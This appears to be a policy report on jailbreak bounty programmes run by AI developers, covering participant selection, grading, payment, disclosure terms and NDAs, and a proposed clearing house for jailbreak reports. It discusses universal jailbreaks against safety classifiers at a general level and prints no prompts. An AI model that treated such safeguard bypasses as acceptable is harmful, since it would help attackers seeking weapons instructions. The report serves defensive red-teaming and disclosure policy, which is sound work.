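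| Anthropic's first invited bounty | 405 people chosen from 800 | Ten answers from one jailbreak | Two months | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in all | 183 active people, 113 reports | No universal jailbreak. Anthropic later cut refusals |
| Anthropic's public challenge | Anyone | Eight answers, preferably from one jailbreak | One week, February 2025 | $55,000 in all | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
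| Anthropic's later rounds | Vetted applicants | Eight answers from one jailbreak, in the published results | From May 2025, now permanent | Up to $25,000, later $35,000 | About 1.7 million queries | Five universal jailbreaks, and redesigned classifiers |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Vetted applicants | Ten answers from one prompt, later five | Rounds from July 2025, now permanent | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not announced | Not announced |
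| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Listed risks from agents, leaks and account abuse, but not jailbreaks | Since March 2026 | Up to $7,500 | Not announced | Not announced |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Anyone | A jailbreak that unlocks dangerous cyber tasks | Since July 2026 | None | Not announced | Not announced |

### Invited or open entry

A developer has good reasons to choose who tests for weapons jailbreaks. A successful participant ends up with dangerous instructions, and the list of questions may reveal what the developer worries about. Anthropic says it stays invite-only for the more practical reason that it can respond quickly to a limited number of people.

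Selecting participants also wastes some of the effort. More than half of the 405 people in Anthropic's first bounty never became active, and the 395 people Anthropic turned away may have included someone who would have succeeded. The public challenge, which had no vetting, attracted nearly twice as many people as had been active in the invited bounty.

Open entry creates more work for the judges, as the large number of $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review and recommend a reputation system for excluding people who have sent misleading reports. Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme avoids one cause of the extra work, because nobody can earn money by sending many trivial variations. But skilled people also have less reason to spend 30 hours looking for a jailbreak.

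A developer could combine the two kinds of entry by letting anyone report a jailbreak they have already found and reserving the questions and free model access for vetted testers.

### Fixed questions or free search

With a fixed list of questions, a developer can compare participants and successive versions of a system. Software can grade the answers by checking them against a rough outline of a complete one. Anthropic needed such a list to produce its table of finds per million queries.

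The result then depends heavily on the list of questions. In the first invited bounty, the model answered the hardest question in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The number of questions matters too. If a jailbreak had an 80 per cent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten questions about 11 per cent of the time and on all five about 33 per cent of the time. Real questions aren't independent, but OpenAI's change from ten questions to five still makes it hard to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.

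Free search can reveal problems that the developer never thought to ask about, such as OLMo's bad legal advice, which a search for answers to ten weapons questions would not have found. The judges then need to know enough about each subject to assess the reports, and at DEF CON they had to consult legal experts. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that cannot judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

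Anthropic's cyber programme falls between the two. Its categories tell researchers what matters, but they can choose their own tasks.

### Paying for complete or partial success

OpenAI's early rounds paid the top prize only for the first complete success. This rule is cheap and easy to explain, but once someone wins, the others have little reason to continue. A person whose jailbreak works on seven of ten questions may also keep working in secret instead of reporting it. In that case, the developer learns nothing about a serious weakness until someone succeeds on all ten. Discretionary awards for partial success help only if participants trust the company to make them.

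Anthropic's first bounty paid according to the number of questions answered, so it collected 113 reports even though none answered them all. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) still objected to its emphasis on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. His point applies more to Anthropic's headline claim than to its payments, since the company did reward partial jailbreaks. Someone planning an attack may need only three answers, and can combine several narrow methods to get them.

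Partial payment can encourage people to send many slight variations of one jailbreak, or to aim for whatever score earns money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid once their answers were half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for more powerful jailbreaks. A sliding scale based on both the detail and the number of answers, like the one in Anthropic's current programme, should reduce that problem.

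The sums are modest for skilled work. Anthropic's first bounty cost about $20 per estimated hour of testing, and the public challenge cost about $15. Four entrants received all the money paid out in the challenge.

### A short window or all year

A short testing period concentrates attention and lets the developer keep the system unchanged while people attack it, but its length can decide the result. If Anthropic had ended its public challenge after five days, it could have announced that 339 people had failed to break the classifiers.

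Short rounds also exclude anyone who finds a jailbreak when applications are closed. By OpenAI's published dates for these rounds, applications closed on 15 September 2025 and reopened on 23 April 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept applications for their biology programmes continuously, which meets the first part of that request.

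A permanent programme is worse for measurement than a temporary one because the model and classifiers change while people test them. A developer could keep a reporting channel open all year and occasionally freeze one version for a month to take measurements.

### What an unbroken system proves

Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 queries to the third version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty's participants fail to find a jailbreak, attackers with more time or better tools may still find one.

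The first invited bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate, this result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. Ten similar testers working full time would spend 1,600 hours in about a month, so the result is compatible with a system that such a team could break in about that time.

The results of the invited bounty and the public challenge also look more different than they are. The challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If the prototype's true rate were the same, the invited bounty would still have had about a 28 per cent chance of finding none. The rates needn't be equal, because the questions, feedback and participants all differed, but a system that was broken and one that wasn't can easily be about equally strong.

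The same caution applies to improvements. Anthropic's production version had the lowest rate of high-risk finds, but that rate is based on one find in 198,000 queries.

| If the production version were only as strong as | Expected high-risk finds | Chance of seeing one or none |
|---|---|---|
| The third version | 1.7 | 48 per cent |
| The first version | 3.7 | 12 per cent |

These calculations treat every query as a separate attempt with the same chance of success. But one person may send thousands of queries while developing a single idea, so the uncertainty is greater. The production version may well be the strongest, and it is cheaper to run, but the bounty alone is only weak evidence that it resists jailbreaks better than the third version did.

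Even a failed bounty provides evidence of how difficult an attack is. Well-known jailbreaks that worked on unprotected models were absent from the successful reports in Anthropic's first bounty, so an attacker would probably have needed to invent a method or at least adapt one. The one high-risk find against the production version took 30 hours, which suggests that a casual user is unlikely to find such a method in an evening. These findings apply only to the version that people tested. The prototype's result, for example, is weak evidence about a later classifier that refuses far fewer requests.

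Real attackers face some obstacles that participants did not, such as suspended accounts and the lack of a grader, but they may have more time and money, and they can buy or share methods. They also don't need a universal jailbreak. The two entrants who completed the public challenge with several jailbreaks did not meet Anthropic's definition of "universal", but they still obtained detailed answers to all eight questions.

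### Reporting a jailbreak without a programme

Bounty participants can at least expect a person to read their reports. Barton-Cooper had no such assurance when he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, and received only an automated reply.

This is Barton-Cooper's own account, and the article he wrote with Gleave quotes no response from xAI. One unanswered email is also too little evidence of how the company treats other reports, and its staff may have fixed the problem without replying. If they did, FAR.AI's later tests showed that the fix did not make Grok hard to jailbreak.

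The two researchers received no acknowledgement through Google's feedback buttons either, and could not use them to describe a method. The separate legal form included a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country. That question is awkward for someone reporting a jailbreak, because dangerous instructions may be legal to possess.

Google may still use the ratings in bulk to find patterns or train its filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could see only what a user sees. They quote Google's general reasons for not running a jailbreak bounty, but they don't quote any reply about their test.

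In the two researchers' experience, getting a report to the right team has depended on knowing someone there. Gleave's organisation has those contacts through its work for developers, but a student with the same jailbreak and no contacts would get only the automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that developers do listen to the organisation, but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

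## Secrecy, publication and the proposal for an independent clearing house

A researcher who gets her jailbreak report to the right team may still have to keep it secret. Whether and when she may publish depends on which programme she used. Even within Anthropic, the terms are much stricter for biological jailbreaks than for cyberattack jailbreaks.

### Three publication rules

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches", and posts a statement from any vendor that disagrees with its assessment. Before then, it shares the details with people it trusts who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw.

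In the June 2026 copy of its general disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and adds, "We ask only to coordinate on the timing". But researchers must wait for written notice from the company before publishing, and the policy doesn't limit how long that may take. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has similar terms, under which researchers sign no NDA and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

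Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology bounties to sign NDAs. Neither company's public terms give an end date for the duty of secrecy, although the agreements that participants sign may be more precise. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. They may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part in it, while Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely. "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA," OpenAI wrote for GPT-5 in August 2025 and again when it opened its GPT-5.5 round in April 2026. The permanent programme it announced in July also requires an NDA.

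| Rule | When the researcher may publish | Whether she may tell other affected developers |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, June 2026 | Whenever she likes. CERT/CC itself normally publishes after 45 days | Yes, and CERT/CC can contact them for her |
| Anthropic's general policy, June 2026 | After written notice from Anthropic, with no deadline | Yes |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme, August 2026 | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
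| Anthropic's biology bounty, March 2026 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, April and July 2026 | No date or exception announced | No exception announced |

Suppose the student joins Anthropic's biology bounty and finds a jailbreak that also works on Lantern's assistant. Anthropic promises in its general policy never to restrict reports about flaws in other companies' services. The bounty's public terms make no exception for such reports, so she would have to ask Anthropic before warning Lantern.

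OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice, which limits publication delays to 30 business days, but it is unclear whether that limit covers bounty participants. Even if it does, the code's exception for risky publications would probably apply to the prompts.

### The terms developers set for their own discoveries

OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds bugs in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports bugs privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it can decide by itself that an exception applies.

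| Situation | OpenAI reports a bug to a vendor | A researcher reports a jailbreak to OpenAI's biology bounty |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient doesn't reply or act | OpenAI may publish | No exception announced |
| Publication would serve the public interest | OpenAI may publish if it considers this essential | No exception announced |
| A government body should know | OpenAI may tell CISA and similar bodies without consent | No exception announced |

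OpenAI sets no strict deadline for vendors. It explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that AI would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. A vendor working on a patch may therefore get more time from OpenAI than from CERT/CC. OpenAI also generally avoids bug bounties, so it seldom has to accept another company's bounty terms.

The two sets of terms cover different dangers, and OpenAI has good reason to keep a biological jailbreak more secret than a bug in a photo gallery. That explains why it restricts the disclosure of prompts and answers. It is a weaker reason not to announce an exception that lets participants warn a government body in confidence, as OpenAI itself may do when it finds a bug.

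Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gives vendors firm dates. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to publish critical and high-severity bugs after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch appears. These periods apply to bugs it reports from 1 January 2027, and the limit for bugs reported earlier is 90 days. If a software maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic gives researchers who report flaws to it no equivalent date after which they may publish.

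### The case for secrecy

Anyone with an account can try a working jailbreak within minutes of reading it, whereas someone who reads about a software bug usually still has to write an exploit and find an unpatched computer.

Publication also helps the potential victims of a software bug, because they can install the patch or switch the program off. CERT/CC is therefore likely to publish sooner when a threat is especially serious. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon should be handled in the opposite way, because the people in danger can do nothing with a public notice and an attacker might be able to use it.

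The developer's fix may also be partial. If a filter reduced a jailbreak's success rate from one attempt in two to one in fifty, an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even after a complete fix, other people could study the published prompt to design variations, or use it on old copies of a downloadable model. Developers also cannot recall dangerous answers that people have already saved.

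Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more openness but agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, and they say Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

These arguments may partly explain Anthropic's stricter terms for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, and the timing supports their explanation. But there is also no patch against a biological weapon, which is another reason for stricter terms.

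### The case against it

Under an NDA, the developer decides what outsiders learn about its failures. Anthropic has published detailed results from its bounties, while OpenAI's announcements contain none, and OpenAI's participants cannot disclose results themselves. An official who wants to know how often biological safeguards fail has to rely on the companies or commission separate tests.

Secrecy can also leave other developers exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a bounty participant may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model it also affects. Before these bounties, in March 2025, Longpre and Appel complained that many researchers reported flaws to only one developer. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share jailbreaks with each other, but DeepSeek and xAI are not members.

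Skilled researchers may refuse to join bounties that require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave say commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were largely critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One commenter who worked on the subject said an NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

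This is thin evidence that NDAs reduce testing, because forum commenters are not a representative sample of skilled testers and nobody has counted the people who decided against applying. Professional evaluators may have a stronger objection to NDAs. Transluce, an independent evaluator, has a disclosure policy under which it gives developers advance notice of serious flaws but remains free to publish. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, requires them to publish and follow a disclosure policy. An evaluator with a policy like Transluce's could not easily also promise to publish nothing without the developer's consent.

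An NDA may also make a jailbreak look less urgent, because Anthropic scores confidential jailbreaks as less discoverable on its draft severity scale. The lower score is reasonable while nobody else has the method, but the developer cannot know when someone else will find it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate one part of their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak concerning biological or other such weapons. Anthropic has had its public form for universal biological jailbreaks since at least March 2026, though the form doesn't help someone with a narrower jailbreak or one that affects another company's model.

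### What a developer can publish safely

Much of the disagreement concerns information that would be of little use to an attacker. In 2000, when CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, Government Technology reported that it would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to attack a flaw. A similar division for dangerous jailbreaks could look like this:

| Information | Publish? | Main consideration |
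|---|---|---|
| Existence of the jailbreak and systems affected | Yes, normally after a fix | An earlier notice tells attackers that a search is worthwhile |
| Severity, with the grader's reasons | Yes | Outsiders can compare developers |
| Dates of the report and the fix | Yes, after the fix | A slow response becomes visible |
| Success rates before and after the fix | Yes, if the remaining rate is low | A partial fix becomes visible, to attackers as well |
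| General kind of technique | Case by case | It may help defenders and attackers alike |
| Full prompts | No | Readers could use or adapt them at once |
| Dangerous answers and test questions | No | Nobody can recall them |

Lantern could write, for example: "On 5 October a researcher reported a universal jailbreak of our assistant. It got answers to seven of eight test questions about biological threats. We rated it high and added a filter on 19 October. The method has failed in all 200 attempts since then." Readers would learn that the safeguard had failed and that the repair took two weeks, but not how to repeat the attack.

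The limits on publishing prompts apply to dangerous subjects. If the student's prompt only gets a model to write limericks, she can publish it in full without endangering anyone.

In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed its rules for partners in Project Glasswing, who had previously had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), they may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. The change shows that a confidential programme can relax its rules without closing, but it doesn't prove that the same terms would be safe for jailbreaks, because the partners' findings come from using a model to look for software bugs.

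OpenAI has also set deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its own models. In September 2026 it announced that it would report straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 business days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer. OpenAI could set similar deadlines for publishing short notices about resolved jailbreaks.

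### Do developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits?

A written report could later help someone sue a developer by showing that the company knew about a danger and failed to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that creating a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

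Their evidence that companies care about liability is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

None of this shows why a company failed to answer a report. OpenAI supported the bill, but it also pays people to send it jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record it supposedly fears. The unanswered report in the article went to xAI, and the article contains no evidence about xAI's reasons. The scholars' warning was about companies documenting their own risks, not about whether they answer reports from outsiders.

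Ignoring an email also does little to avoid creating a record, because the researcher keeps a copy and an automatic reply helps to prove that the message arrived. A lawyer could then argue that the company received a warning and did nothing. Fear of liability more plausibly explains why a company would never open a reporting channel, or would tell staff not to write down their assessment of a report. Internal documents from a lawsuit might settle the question, but until some appear, the liability argument is a reasonable guess about motives.

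### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to take four steps immediately:

1. Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the rules for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would count such decisions in its published statistics.
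3. Accept reports all year, on a wide range of harms.
4. Regularly share jailbreaks and defences with other developers, and publish how much they share.

In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would check researchers' identities, accept their reports and grade them by a common standard. Outside specialists would examine the answers. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers to publish, pay them from a fund that developers provide, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how quickly each model's developer fixes them.

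The idea of a clearing house predates Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process by which developers could tell each other about significant risks and their remedies. Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025, and FLARE-AI has since built part of the route for sending reports from finders to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add common grading, payment and public statistics.

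The four immediate steps look easier to defend than the proposed clearing house, because each developer could take the first three alone. Anthropic has already run a jailbreak programme for Fable 5 without an NDA. The clearing house proposal leaves harder questions unanswered.

### Who would pay

Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no budget, and rewards alone could be expensive. In Gleave's research, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At Anthropic's top reward of $35,000, rewarding a hundred would cost $3.5 million. FAR.AI spent about $58 per universal jailbreak it found in xAI's Grok 4.5, so that reward would be roughly 600 times the cost of finding one.

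The clearing house would have to pay for each distinct weakness, and experts would have to decide when two jailbreaks exploit the same one. If developers paid for flaws in their own models, the developers with the weakest safeguards would owe the most. That would give members a sensible incentive to improve their safeguards, but it would also give those developers a reason not to join.

Funding from developers would also make the organisation less independent, because it would be grading its own funders. A fixed annual fee would help, because no company could reduce its payments after a bad grade. Government funding would avoid this conflict but would not guarantee enough staff. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC may decline valid reports for lack of time or resources.

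The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage a US government clearing house called Gold Eagle, which coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Jailbreaks are flaws in the models themselves, so handling them would probably require a separate mandate and different experts.

### Keeping the dangerous material safe

A clearing house that stored every unfixed jailbreak and the answers it produced would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. FLARE-AI avoids this by keeping no central copy of reports by default. The organisation Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could not avoid it as easily, because its graders would need to see the answers, and it might also host shared data for training filters.

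The clearing house could reduce the danger by storing prompts separately from answers and deleting the answers after grading. Researchers could send redacted answers first, as Barton-Cooper did with xAI, and specialists could reproduce the full versions on a secure system if necessary. The clearing house would need every developer's permission to do this.

Notifying everyone at once also increases the risk of a leak. In an invented example where each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 4 per cent with two recipients and 18 per cent with ten. The clearing house should therefore test each model first and send the jailbreak only to developers whose models it affects. Government bodies could often manage with just the severity grade and a list of affected systems.

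Checking the identity of everyone who submits a report would do less for security, because someone who submits a jailbreak already has it. A strict check might also discourage people from reporting. The organisation could accept anonymous reports and check only people who want payment or access to confidential material.

### What if developers refuse?

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but a clearing house could not credibly threaten to publish a working biological jailbreak. It could announce that a named developer had left a serious jailbreak unfixed for 60 days, but that would also alert attackers to the flaw. Publishing the delay after the fix would be safer but would put less pressure on the developer.

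Statistics could also make developers that join look worse than those that stay out, since a member might have 40 recorded jailbreaks and a non-member none. To prevent this, the clearing house would have to test non-members' models too, or at least publish how much testing each count was based on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers promise to join a shared severity framework if their competitors do the same, which would ease the fear of going first.

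Researchers who have not signed an NDA could still send reports to the clearing house without a developer's agreement. It could then pass on a warning, but only the developer could change a hosted model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see their proposed clearing house as a basis for mandatory repair deadlines, which would require a law or regulator.

The Frontier Model Forum intends its Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026 to be a standard for grading jailbreaks across companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Once the Forum has finished revising the framework, a clearing house could use it to grade cyberattack jailbreaks. The clearing house would still need a scale for biological jailbreaks, which are subject to the strictest non-disclosure agreements.
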